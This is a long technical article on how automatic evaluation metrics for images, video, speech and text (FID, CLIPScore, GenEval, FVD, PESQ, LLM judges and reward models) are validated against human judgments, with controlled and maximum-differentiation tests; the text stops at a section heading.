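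Six models are too few to show that FID is unrelated to how realistic pictures look. The p-value of 0.96 means that if there were no relation, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur 96% of the time, not that there is a 96% chance of no relation. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.8, so the data are consistent with a strong relation in either direction.

The result also depends heavily on one model, the StyleGAN trained on CelebA. Its FID of 131.7 is oddly high for pictures that fooled people half the time, and without it the correlation becomes −0.8. Pooling the two datasets is also questionable, because the CelebA pictures were 64 pixels wide and the FFHQ pictures 1,024, and FID compared each model's pictures with the photographs it was trained on.

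The same paper includes four models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. It reports a correlation of 0.600 between FID and human error rates for these models, which would mean that FID tended to give better scores to less convincing pictures. The correlation calculated from the published scores is −0.8, and the paper seems to have swapped FID's figure with another metric's. The recalculated correlation is better for FID, but four models are even weaker evidence than six.

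### Forty-one models in 2023

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger study in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They collected 207,000 responses from over 1,000 paid participants, who saw one picture at a time and judged whether it was real or generated. The generated pictures came from 41 models covering four datasets: 13 for CIFAR-10, 11 for ImageNet, nine for the FFHQ faces and eight for photographs of bedrooms.

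Stein and colleagues found that diffusion models fooled people most often on every dataset except FFHQ, where they did about as well as GANs. Yet GANs often had the better FID. Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric that used Inception-v3 features correlated strongly with people's error rates.

They then kept the Fréchet formula but took the features from DINOv2, a newer network trained without category labels on a large and varied collection of pictures. With these features, the Fréchet distance agreed much better with people's judgements and no longer favoured GANs. The fault therefore lay mostly in the features used to describe each picture, and much less in the formula that compares them.

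Differences in variety did not explain why FID disagreed with the human participants about the ImageNet models. This was a plausible explanation because the participants judged only realism, while FID also penalises a lack of variety. If diffusion models made realistic pictures that were all alike, they would deserve a worse FID. Stein and colleagues tested this by measuring how varied each model's pictures were within a category, such as one breed of dog. GigaGAN, for example, was much further from the variety of the training photographs than most of the diffusion models, but had a better FID than they did.

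They also checked whether people were mistaking unusual pictures for fakes, which would have counted against the more varied models. An average of 13 people had judged each real photograph, and they did not mistake the rarer ones for fakes more often. The models that scored best with DINOv2 features were not just copying their training pictures, except on CIFAR-10.

The diversity check is persuasive, but it measured variety with features from DINOv2, the network the study went on to recommend. The researchers also chose DINOv2 after comparing several networks on the same human responses. Its agreement with people therefore looks somewhat better than it would on new models, and VQEG's organisers would have asked for another test.

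The problem with the face dataset, FFHQ, is still unresolved. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) reused the 2023 responses to test metrics that, unlike Fréchet distances, measure how close each generated picture is to real ones. With features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the best metric had correlations of 0.95, 0.82 and 0.97 with people's error rates on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms. On FFHQ, no correlation was statistically significant with either DINOv2 or DINOv3 features. Salvy and colleagues note that the original study had found the same problem on FFHQ.

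This study gives no good evidence that switching to DINOv2 helps anyone who generates faces. The metrics may still work on faces, because with nine models a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant, and people found little difference between most types of model on FFHQ.

### Why FID went wrong

Inception-v3 was trained to recognise 1,000 categories, mostly animals and objects, and this training did little to make it represent anything else. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues examined the effect on FID by using heatmaps to show which parts of an image influence the score. When Stein and colleagues applied the method to FFHQ, the influential parts were usually outside the person's face. In bedroom images, FID depended mainly on a single object. A generator could therefore draw much better eyes and skin without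 improving its FID.

FID also underrated diffusion models on ImageNet itself, so the categories can't be the whole explanation. The heatmaps there showed that Inception-v3 relied on small parts of the picture, while DINOv2 usually used its overall structure.

A low FID can also mislead when the features work as intended. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model from 2022, using captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. FID got worse when they increased the number of noise-removal steps from 15 to 50, even though more steps reduce numerical errors in each picture. The same change improved the score from ImageReward, a metric trained to predict which pictures people prefer.

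To find out why, they split FID into parts. FID is the smallest average squared distance that the real pictures' features would have to move for the real set to have the same means and covariances as the generated one. By Pythagoras's theorem, a squared distance is the sum of the squared distances along perpendicular directions, so each direction in the 2,048-dimensional feature space contributes a definite share of the score.

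At 50 steps, one direction accounted for 24% of FID, and no other for more than 4%. Lee and Kim compared it with 24 concepts, each defined by a pair of opposite descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. The best match was simplicity of composition. COCO's photographs tend to be cluttered, and the generated pictures became simpler as the number of steps rose. About two-thirds of the increase in FID lay along this direction.

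That share refers to the net increase. Contributions from about 440 directions rose by 1.62 times the net amount, while contributions from the other 1,600 fell by 0.62 times that amount. Simpler composition therefore accounted for about 40% of the total rise, which is still a lot for one direction. The label "simpler composition" is approximate because the concepts only partly matched the direction, and the evidence of better quality comes from ImageReward rather than human ratings. But the explanation is plausible, and it doesn't depend on Inception-v3, since the largest direction with DINOv2 features also corresponded to simple composition.

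### Whether FID should match people at all

FID's defenders can reply that it measures how closely a generated set resembles a reference set, not the quality of single pictures. A program that produced the same flawless portrait every time would fool everyone in a real-or-fake test, but it would rightly get a terrible FID score.

For example, one of the two StyleGAN versions trained on FFHQ was truncated, meaning that it avoided its more unusual outputs, which made the faces more convincing but less varied. Truncation raised the human error rate from 19.0% to 27.6% and worsened FID from 4.4 to 13.8. Both results can be right, because the human error rate measures realism, while FID also measures variety. Similarly, Stable Diffusion's pictures did become less like COCO's when they became simpler.

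The reply correctly describes what the formula measures, but it doesn't justify how people use FID. Developers routinely treat a lower FID as evidence of better pictures when they choose designs and settings, and some train generators directly to lower a Fréchet distance. A shortcut that speeds up a generator can make every picture slightly worse and still pass an FID check.

FID can also be an inaccurate measure of similarity to the reference set. GigaGAN had a better FID than most of the diffusion models, even though its variety was further from that of the real photographs and people generally found the diffusion models' images more realistic. This kind of similarity is hard to check against human judgments, since nobody can look at 50,000 pictures and rate how well their variety matches that of another 50,000. Separate tests of realism and variety are more useful, because people can at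 least check realism directly.

### Restored photographs

Older image metrics also had trouble scoring images from GANs. When a GAN sharpens a blurry photograph, it often invents texture that looks right but differs from the original in detail. Suppose a strip of grass has pixel values of 100, 140, 100 and 140. A GAN restores it as 140, 100, 140 and 100, which looks like the same grass shifted by one pixel. Another program returns a flat grey patch, with 120 for every pixel. The GAN's version has a PSNR of 16.1 dB, while the grey patch has 22.1 dB, which is 6 dB better.

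Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020) built the *PIPAL* test collection to measure how much this matters, because earlier collections contained no GAN-restored pictures. It has 29,000 pictures, made by applying 40 kinds of distortion to 250 originals, according to *Image restoration quality assessment based on regional differential information entropy* (2021). People made over 1.13 million judgments of them. Gu and colleagues concluded that existing metrics could not fairly evaluate GAN-based restoration, and that the gap between metric scores and perceived quality was growing as the restoration programs improved. They improved learned metrics by changing how the networks shrink a picture internally, so that small shifts in texture mattered less.

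### Unfamiliar voices

Speech researchers have tested MOS predictors on new systems more systematically. *Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks* (Cooper, Huang and colleagues, 2021) showed that a predictor can be very accurate on recordings from the listening test it was trained on and still do badly on another test. Speech synthesisers missing from the training data were especially hard to score. Predictors based on wav2vec2, a network pretrained on unlabelled speech, did much better on new tests.

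The VoiceMOS Challenge made these comparisons into a public contest. In its first round, which Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022*, describe, 22 teams predicted ratings for speech from 187 systems. A second track used more recent systems from a separate listening test in Chinese, and gave teams only 136 rated recordings to learn from. *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025) lists the best results:

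| Track | Best rank correlation | Best typical error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.939 | 0.30 points |
| New listening test in Chinese | 0.979 | 0.17 points |

The correlation was higher on the new test than on the main one, so metrics don't always fail on new systems. But these figures compare each system's average score, and averages hide errors on single recordings. The 136 rated recordings also helped the metrics, and the organisers considered the second track only partly unfamiliar. Huang and colleagues still found that scores were hard to predict for systems absent from those recordings.

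The next round gave teams no ratings from the new listening tests. Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2023*, report that ten teams took part and that the results surprised the organisers. Two sets of French synthetic speech differed widely in how predictable their ratings were, and ratings of singing were easier to predict than expected. If specialists can't guess where a predictor will work, a company with a new kind of voice needs some listener ratings of its own. The first round suggests that even a hundred or so could help a great deal.

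### GenEval and better generators

The GenEval benchmark checks whether a generated picture matches a prompt such as "five cars on the street". It uses an object detector to find and count the objects and another network, CLIP, to check their colours. In its original validation, *GenEval* (2023) reported 83% agreement with human annotators, who agreed with each other 88% of the time. That was a good result for the generators of the time.

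*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators and 23,226 human annotations. The second column of the table shows the share of pictures that GenEval accepted, and the third shows the share that a majority of three annotators accepted. The last column is calculated from those results.

| Generator | GenEval | People | GenEval with fixed error rates |
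|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 44.9% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 53.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 64.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 66.0% |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 63.6% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 75.8% |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human judgments for the two oldest image generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. GenEval also ranked Gemini third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it first. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points on GenEval, so errors this large make many of those claims meaningless.

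Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap "benchmark drift" and attribute it to changes in the pictures. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO, whose images usually show dining tables from above, surrounded by chairs. When Bagel generated a table in a different style, the detector labelled it a bench, and GenEval marked the picture wrong.

This surely happens, but a growing gap can appear even if GenEval's error rates never change. Suppose it always rejects 20% of correct pictures and accepts 19% of incorrect ones. For a weak generator, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. A strong generator makes few incorrect pictures, so almost all of GenEval's mistakes are rejections of correct ones. The last column of the table shows the scores these fixed rates would produce. The rates were chosen to fit the first and last rows, but the scores they produce for Stable Diffusion XL and Flux are also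 within a point of the actual ones.

For the other four generators, GenEval was about four to six points more accurate than the fixed rates predict. Its error therefore seems to vary between generators, and the gap also grows automatically as generators improve. Either way, the original validation could not have revealed the problem, because the generators available then made so many real mistakes.

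A more recent audit supports the view that most of the pictures GenEval now rejects are good. *EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for making generators follow complicated prompts, used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 pictures that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them (84%). An LLM judge is a poor substitute for human annotators here, but this figure is in line with human scores. GenEval rejected 24.6% of Gemini's pictures, and the human scores imply that at least 72% of those rejections were wrong.

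The replacement benchmark, GenEval 2, has harder prompts, and human raters judged that the best generator satisfied only 35.8% of them. Its evaluator queries a vision-language model about each part of the prompt separately. Kamath and colleagues expect this method to drift less, but still recommend checking it regularly against human judgments.

### When an LLM judge scores a stronger model

LLM judges regularly score models that are newer than themselves, and sometimes more capable. In an extreme case, a judge solves each mathematics problem itself and accepts only answers that match its own. If the judge is right on 70% of the problems, a perfect model scores 70%, while an exact copy of the judge scores 100%. Real judges also read the reasoning, and can often recognise a good solution they couldn't have found. But a judge that relies partly on its own answer will tend to underrate a stronger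 model, much as GenEval underrated Gemini.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well judges evaluate answers from newer models. They trained three small models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. Some judges were trained only on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, while the newer models solved 42–50%. A judge got credit only if it chose the correct answer whichever of the two was shown first.

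Every judge trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers to the same questions. Training on the newer answers instead always helped, by up to 7.6 percentage points. The effects were similar but smaller on multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

At least part of the drop occurred because the answers were unfamiliar to the judges, whether they were newer or older than the ones the judges were trained on. Stronger models might also make subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any judge to catch. If that were the only cause, judges trained on the newer answers should have found the older ones easier, but with one exception they did worse on them.

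In this experiment, "stronger" means stronger than the models that produced the training answers. Some of the newer models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, were much larger than the judges, but others were smaller than the largest judge. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence about new models than about models stronger than the judge. All the judges were small and specially trained, and a large general-purpose model may depend less on familiar answers than these judges did.

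Evidence from 2026 is more indirect. GPT-5.4-mini's failure on model-written legal solutions in *BenGER* suggests that the source of an answer still matters for newer judges. Norman and colleagues found a high kappa for Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench. This is some reassurance about the best judges, but the benchmark dates from 2024, so Claude was judging answers from much older models. Its kappa could be much lower on answers from a model as capable as itself.

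A reference solution can help a judge that can't solve the problem, as it did for GPT-4 on MT-Bench's mathematics questions. When the answers are unfamiliar, the judge can be trained on newer ones. Singh and colleagues found that this further training worked about as well as retraining from scratch for two of the three judges. Judges trained from scratch on newer answers were also almost as accurate on older answers as judges trained on the older ones. Updating a judge is therefore fairly safe, provided that researchers rescore the older models with the new version before comparing them with newer models.

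## Testing for faults the evaluator does not notice

An evaluator can agree well with people overall and still miss a particular fault, because few of the outputs they both scored had it. Engineers look for missed faults with controlled tests. They change one thing about an output, work out how the score should change, and check whether it changes that way. The brightened and grainy photographs with the same PSNR were a test of this kind. A controlled test needs few human ratings, and sometimes none, because the engineer already knows how the score should change. But somebody has to think of the fault first, and it can be hard to change only one thing.

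### Making two metrics disagree

*Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) describes a way to search for faults that nobody has thought of. The method compares two metrics and shows people only the pictures on which the metrics disagree most.

They explain the method with two simple theories about how strongly a bright square stands out from a darker background. The first uses the difference in brightness, and the second divides that difference by the brightness of the background. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 250, and the starting picture has a background of 50 and a square of 100. The difference is 50 and the ratio is 1. The method keeps one of these constant and makes the other as large and as small as possible.

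| Held constant | One extreme | Other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of 50 | 10, 60 (ratio 5) | 200, 250 (ratio 0.25) |
| Ratio of 1 | 10, 20 (difference 10) | 125, 250 (difference 125) |

People then look at each pair and say which square stands out more. If nearly everyone picks the same square in the top row, the first theory is wrong, because it predicts no difference. The bottom row tests the second theory in the same way.

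Photographs have far too many pixels for this to work by hand, so Wang and Simoncelli had a computer search for the extremes. They compared MSE, the basis of PSNR, with SSIM:

1. Add random noise to a photograph, which sets the starting MSE.
2. Calculate which small change to the pixels would raise SSIM fastest, and remove the part of that change that would alter the MSE.
3. Make the change and correct any remaining drift in the MSE.
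4. Repeat until SSIM stops rising, then start again from the noisy photograph and lower SSIM instead.
5. Swap the two metrics and repeat the whole process.
6. Show people each pair of extremes beside the original and ask which looks better.

Ten photographs at ten noise levels gave 200 pairs. Five viewers, one of them an author, judged each pair twice. With very little noise, they could only guess. At medium and high levels, they easily told apart pictures with equal MSE but had much more trouble with pictures with equal SSIM. SSIM therefore did better, but some pictures with equal SSIM still differed visibly because one had severe damage concentrated in a few spots.

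On TID2013, SSIM did no better than PSNR. This doesn't conflict with Wang and Simoncelli's result, because their search covers every possible picture, including ones that no camera or compression program would produce. They list this as a limitation. They also point out that the method can refute a metric but can't prove one correct, since the search may stop before reaching the worst case.

In *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, Ma, Duanmu and colleagues avoid unnatural pictures by choosing from a large existing pool. They group pictures that one metric scores nearly the same, then show people the two in each group that a rival metric scores highest and lowest. This also works for metrics too complicated for the step-by-step search. The number of pairs depends on the number of metrics, not the size of the pool, so engineers can add a million pictures without needing more human judgments.

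### CLIPScore's original validation

CLIPScore, which rates how well a picture matches a text, relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web. One network turns a picture into a list of 512 numbers, $v$, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length, $c$. The cosine of the angle between the two lists measures how similar they are. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define the score as

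$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)\qquad\text{where}\qquad\cos(c,v)=\frac{c\cdot v}{\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

In practice the cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying them by 2.5 spreads them over a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a cosine of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75.

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to grade captions that programs had written for existing photographs, and they validated it carefully for that job. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.512 with one set of 17,000 expert ratings. The best earlier metric reached 0.501 and needed four or five human-written captions for comparison, while CLIPScore needed none. They also tested it on 250 of their own photographs that had never been online, so CLIP could not have memorised them. CLIPScore chose the caption that most of the researchers preferred in 86% of cases, compared with 72% for a rule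 of always choosing the shorter caption.

A controlled test compared the scores of true captions with those of copies in which one noun had been swapped for a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption scored higher in 87.2% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. People reach about 92% on a similar task.

CLIPScore did badly on newspaper captions, which tend to explain why a picture matters instead of describing it. It agreed with people on 65% of pairs, against 93% for METEOR, an older metric that compares a caption's words with those of a human-written one. Hessel and colleagues advised against using CLIPScore for news captions. The metric was valid for literal descriptions of pictures, mostly photographs.

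Researchers then began using CLIPScore to rank image generators, and Lee and Kim list it among the usual ways to measure the quality of a generated picture. Ranking generators means comparing different pictures for the same text, whereas the captioning tests compared different texts for the same photograph. Prompts for generators also often specify which object has which colour, or who is doing what to whom. If a prompt asks for a red cube on a blue sphere and the generator draws a blue cube on a red sphere, every word in the prompt still matches something in the picture. The noun-swap test could not show how CLIPScore would handle this error, because a new noun always changes which objects the caption mentions.

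### Word order, attributes and relations

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built *Winoground* to test this. Each of its 400 items has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". One part of the test asks for the right picture for each caption, which is what a metric has to do when it ranks generators. The version of CLIP that CLIPScore uses chose both pictures correctly on 10.5% of items, compared with 88.5% for people.

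Tossing a coin would get both choices right 25% of the time, so CLIP did worse than chance, as you would expect from a metric that mostly ignores word order. Such a metric gives both captions nearly the same score for any one picture, so it picks the same picture both times and gets one choice wrong. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (Diwan, Berry and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that some items are also hard for other reasons, such as tiny details or unusual wording, but people coped with those too.

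Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*. CLIP had to choose between two captions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. It was right 59% of the time on pairs such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", and 62% of the time when two objects swapped their attributes, as in "the paved road and the white house" and "the white road and the paved house".

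CLIP's training explains these errors. In each training step, CLIP sees a batch of pictures with their captions and has to match them up. For picture $i$, training reduces the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between picture $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is low when a picture's own caption scores well above the others in the batch. If the others describe a bus, a wedding and a bowl of soup, the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to find the right caption. The batch almost never contains a caption with the same words in another order, so CLIP gains very little by learning who is eating what.

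Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this explanation by training CLIP further with rearranged captions in the batch. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on attributes. But Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *SugarCrepe* that tests like this one can exaggerate such gains. Rearranging a caption can make it absurd as well as false, as in "the grass is eating the horse", so a program can often reject it without using the picture. Winoground avoids this problem because each of its captions is true of one of the pictures.

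### How far newer metrics have closed the gap

VQAScore, which Lin, Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a model trained to answer questions about images instead of comparing two lists of numbers. The score is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether a picture shows what the prompt describes. On Winoground, VQAScore got every choice of picture and caption right for 46% of items, compared with 8% for CLIP and 85.5% for people.

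In 2025, Zhu, Zhang and Tang reported in *Test-Time Matching* that GPT-4.1 had exceeded human performance on Winoground. Their method relied on each caption belonging to exactly one of the two pictures, which let the model look for the best overall match. An evaluator that scores a single generated picture doesn't have that information, so the result shows that the model could recognise the differences, but not that it would score one picture correctly on its own.

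Multimodal judges, LLM judges that can also look at pictures, have also missed some kinds of fault. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson compared several judges with people's overall preferences between generated pictures. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.461, higher than VQAScore's 0.356. The researchers then gave the judges controlled tests of one property each. One test used computer-drawn human bodies, half of which had joints bent in impossible ways.

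| Evaluator | Body is possible or not | Object is on the side the prompt gives |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.2% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 75.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0% | 71.0% |
| Best specially trained model | 57.6% | 91.2% |

Guessing would score 50% on the bodies, so GPT-4o could not do that task at all, despite its fair agreement with people overall. The judges often rejected normal but energetic poses, such as running or kicking a ball. When asked to estimate the joint angles first, they gave sensible angles, but their verdicts did not improve. These models all date from 2024, and stronger ones may not have this weakness. The test is easy to repeat because a program draws the bodies, so nobody has to label the impossible ones by hand.

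### Flicker in video

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies FID's formula to video, normally using features from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in short clips. A good video metric should penalise both ugly frames and unnatural movement. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (Ge, Mahapatra et al., 2024) tests whether FVD penalises both.

The researchers made two damaged copies of each real video. In one, every frame was warped or blurred in the same way. In the other, the damage was equally strong but varied randomly from frame to frame, so the picture wobbled and flickered. FID, which was calculated on individual frames, differed by about 1% or less between the two sets, confirming that the frames were equally bad. Any larger change in FVD therefore had to come from the flicker.

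FVD rose by 14–18% on four of the six video collections, by only 3.6% on a collection of faces, and by 35.7% on time-lapse films of the sky. In another example, videos with severe flicker got a slightly better FVD score than steady ones because the flickering frames were a little less warped.

A rise of 14–18% may not sound negligible, but its size depends on how badly damaged the frames already are. Lee and Kim rebuilt the test and found that flicker from changing blur raised FVD by 41% at the mildest level of damage but by only 7% at the harshest. Ge and colleagues averaged over five levels, which hides this variation. Still, the same formula reacted much more strongly with features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained to fill in missing parts of unlabelled videos. With warped frames, the VideoMAE-v2 score rose about five times as much as the standard FVD did.

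Ge and colleagues also froze generated videos by repeating the first frame 16 times. They then selected 2,048 of 16,384 frozen clips that gave the lowest possible FVD. The table shows the results for DIGAN, a generator trained on the sky films. The scores are not comparable across the two columns.

| Generated clips | Standard FVD | FVD with VideoMAE-v2 features |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 157 | 175 |
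| Frozen | 231 | 408 |
| Frozen and selected | 116 | 363 |

The selected still pictures scored better on the standard FVD than the moving clips did. Selection probably did pick better-looking frames, but that should not make up for having no motion at all. This was the worst case. With another generator, frozen sky videos scored about the same as moving ones, and on videos of people the moving clips always scored better.

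I3D neglects motion because it can recognise many actions from a single frame. A saxophone in the picture is enough to identify "playing saxophone", because no other category in its training data includes one. Ge and colleagues compared two networks trained on the same videos, one to name the action and the other to fill in missing parts. The second was much more sensitive to flicker, so the training task mattered more than the videos.

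LLM judges that watch video can miss brief faults simply because they see only some of the frames. If a judge sees two frames per second, a flash that lasts a tenth of a second will usually fall between them. *Omni-Judge* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings of a judge that can process video and audio together with those of six doctoral students, using clips with sound from the generators Sora 2 and Veo 3. The judge did well on whether the picture and sound matched the prompt, but worse on video quality and on whether the sound was in time with the picture. The paper attributes the weaker results to the judge's limited time resolution.

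### The same tests for LLM judges

Most of these tests carry over directly to judges of text.

| Change to the material | What a sound judge does |
|---|---|
| Show the two answers in the opposite order | Chooses the same answer |
| Repeat an answer's points in other words | Does not raise its score |
| Add headings, bold type or citations | Keeps its verdict |
| Name a different author | Keeps its verdict |
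| Insert an error into a good answer | Lowers its score |
| Pair the judge's own wrong answer with another model's right one | Chooses the right one |

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders and found that it returned the same verdict only 65% of the time. In 2026, Norman and colleagues still found strong position bias in some judges but hardly any in others. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the 2023 test used similar answers, which make it easy to change a verdict.

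Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded them with reworded copies of the same items. As judges, GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in only two. By 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no link between an answer's length and the judge's verdict, so crude padding seems to be a much smaller problem than it was.

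Length still distorts some of the simpler metrics for text. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) scored five small models' answers to questions from Reddit. BERTScore, which compares an answer with human replies using a neural network's representation of each word, seemed to separate the models by up to 0.63 standard deviations, but the largest gap fell to 0.09 after the researchers corrected for length. The correction may also have removed some real differences, if the models that wrote better answers also tended to write shorter or longer ones.

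In an even simpler controlled test, the same study paired each question with an answer that a model had written for a different question. BERTScore's main figure fell by only one to three points from about 86, so a score of 86% is very weak evidence that an answer is relevant. Scores from three LLM judges fell by 2.0 to 3.5 standard deviations. The judges passed the test easily, but an answer to a different question is an easy fault to detect.

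**Style.** *RM-Bench*, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), tests reward models. Its hardest comparisons set a short, plain, correct answer against a long, well-formatted one with a subtle mistake. The leading reward models at the time averaged 46.6% accuracy on these, slightly worse than guessing. In 2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that a model with 8 billion parameters had averaged 92.8% over RM-Bench's easy, medium and hard comparisons. It must therefore have got at least 78% of the hard ones right, even if it made no mistakes on the others.

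Training a judge to resist one surface feature doesn't necessarily protect it from others, such as the added citations that swayed GPT-5.5 in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

**Named author.** Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on social and political topics. The models gave very similar ratings when no source was named. When the same texts were attributed to a Chinese author, all four models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, gave lower ratings. The study tested opinions rather than answers to questions, but removing the names is an easy way to avoid the problem in either case.

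In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) damaged good answers in 22 ways. On average, the LLM judges missed the loss of quality more than half the time. Judges in 2026 do well when the error is obvious, but with Zhao and colleagues' strict prompts they often called a tie when one answer's only flaw was a missing necessary step. Engineers should therefore insert errors of the size that matters for the task, because a judge that catches a wrong date may not catch a missing safety check.

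Win rates alone can't show that a judge is biased toward its own answers, because those answers may be better. If a judge solves 80% of a set of problems and a rival solves 60%, the judge should prefer its own answers more often. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated bias from justified preference by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks whose answers a program could check. Much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified. But when their own answers were wrong, strong models were more likely than weak ones to prefer them anyway. Such cases were less common for strong models because they made fewer mistakes. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the bias.

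### Why average agreement hides these faults

A judge can fail these tests and still agree well with people, because surface features usually go together with quality. Suppose a judge always chooses the better-formatted answer when the formatting clearly differs, and an engineer checks it on 100 pairs. In 50 of them the formatting is similar, and the judge gets 45 right. In the other 50, the better-formatted answer is also the better answer 42 times. The judge agrees with people on 87 pairs, which looks excellent, but it is wrong on all eight pairs where format and quality conflict.

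If a developer then trains a model to format everything well without improving the content, nearly every comparison with an equally good but plainer model will have a clear difference in formatting. The judge will choose the new model almost every time, and the developer could not have predicted this from the original 87%.

Tests can also fail to reveal that an evaluator misses rare faults, because those misses barely change average agreement. GPT-4o's results on impossible bodies had a similar explanation, since most pairs of generated pictures differ in many ways besides anatomy.

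Engineers can report agreement separately for the pairs where a surface feature and quality conflict, but only for features they have thought of. Maximum differentiation helps with the features they haven't thought of. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) uses it to pick the prompts on which two language models' answers differ most, and people then judge which answer is better.

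Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, applied the method to ten reward models. They collected answers to 1,000 prompts from a pool of 20 language models. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, they selected the ten pairs of answers on which the two models disagreed most, 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 then decided which answer in each pair was better.

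The ranking differed a lot from RewardBench 2's. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that did so well on RM-Bench came last, agreeing with Claude on only 24.9% of its pairs. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters came first, with 91.6%.

Each figure shows only how a model fared against these particular rivals on the most disputed cases, so 24.9% doesn't mean that the model is usually wrong. The ten figures average 49.9%, which is what you would get if the two reward models in each pairing nearly always chose opposite answers, so that one was right and the other wrong. The ranking may also have been affected by how Luo and colleagues rescaled each model's scores, setting the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. A single extreme score would squeeze all of a model's other scores together, and the pairs selected for comparisons with that model would then be mostly those where its rival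 was most confident.

Using Claude as the referee is a bigger weakness. Automated evaluators disagree most on these cases, so this is where another automated evaluator most needs checking. At three minutes a pair, one person could judge all 450 pairs in less than 23 hours.

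## Testing what happens when systems are trained to raise the score

A metric's errors do little harm when few outputs trigger them. Training a network to raise the score can make them common, because the network will move towards whatever the metric overrates. For example, a speech metric might agree exactly with listeners on 9,990 out of 10,000 recordings but give its highest scores to the other ten, which sound terrible. If true quality ranges evenly from 1 to 5, the metric's correlation with listeners is still 0.99. A random sample of 100 recordings has a 90% chance of containing none of the ten, but picking the highest-scoring recording from all 10,000 will always give a terrible one.

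Engineers can test a metric for this problem by training a system to raise the score and then asking people about the results. Speech researchers have done this with PESQ.

### How PESQ works

PESQ compares a processed recording with the clean original in four stages:

1. Set both recordings to the same level (roughly, their volume) and line them up in time.
2. Convert each one into an estimate of how loud every band of frequencies sounds to a listener from moment to moment.
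3. Measure the differences between the two, called disturbances, and combine them over frequency and time.
4. Convert the result into a predicted MOS.

PESQ is now also the usual metric for speech enhancement, the removal of noise from recordings. Neural networks learn to do this from noisy recordings paired with clean ones. To train a network on a score, engineers have to calculate how each small change in the network's output would change the score. Some of PESQ's steps don't allow that, so they use a slightly modified version that does. This version skips time alignment because the network's output is already aligned with the clean recording.

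### A network trained only on PESQ

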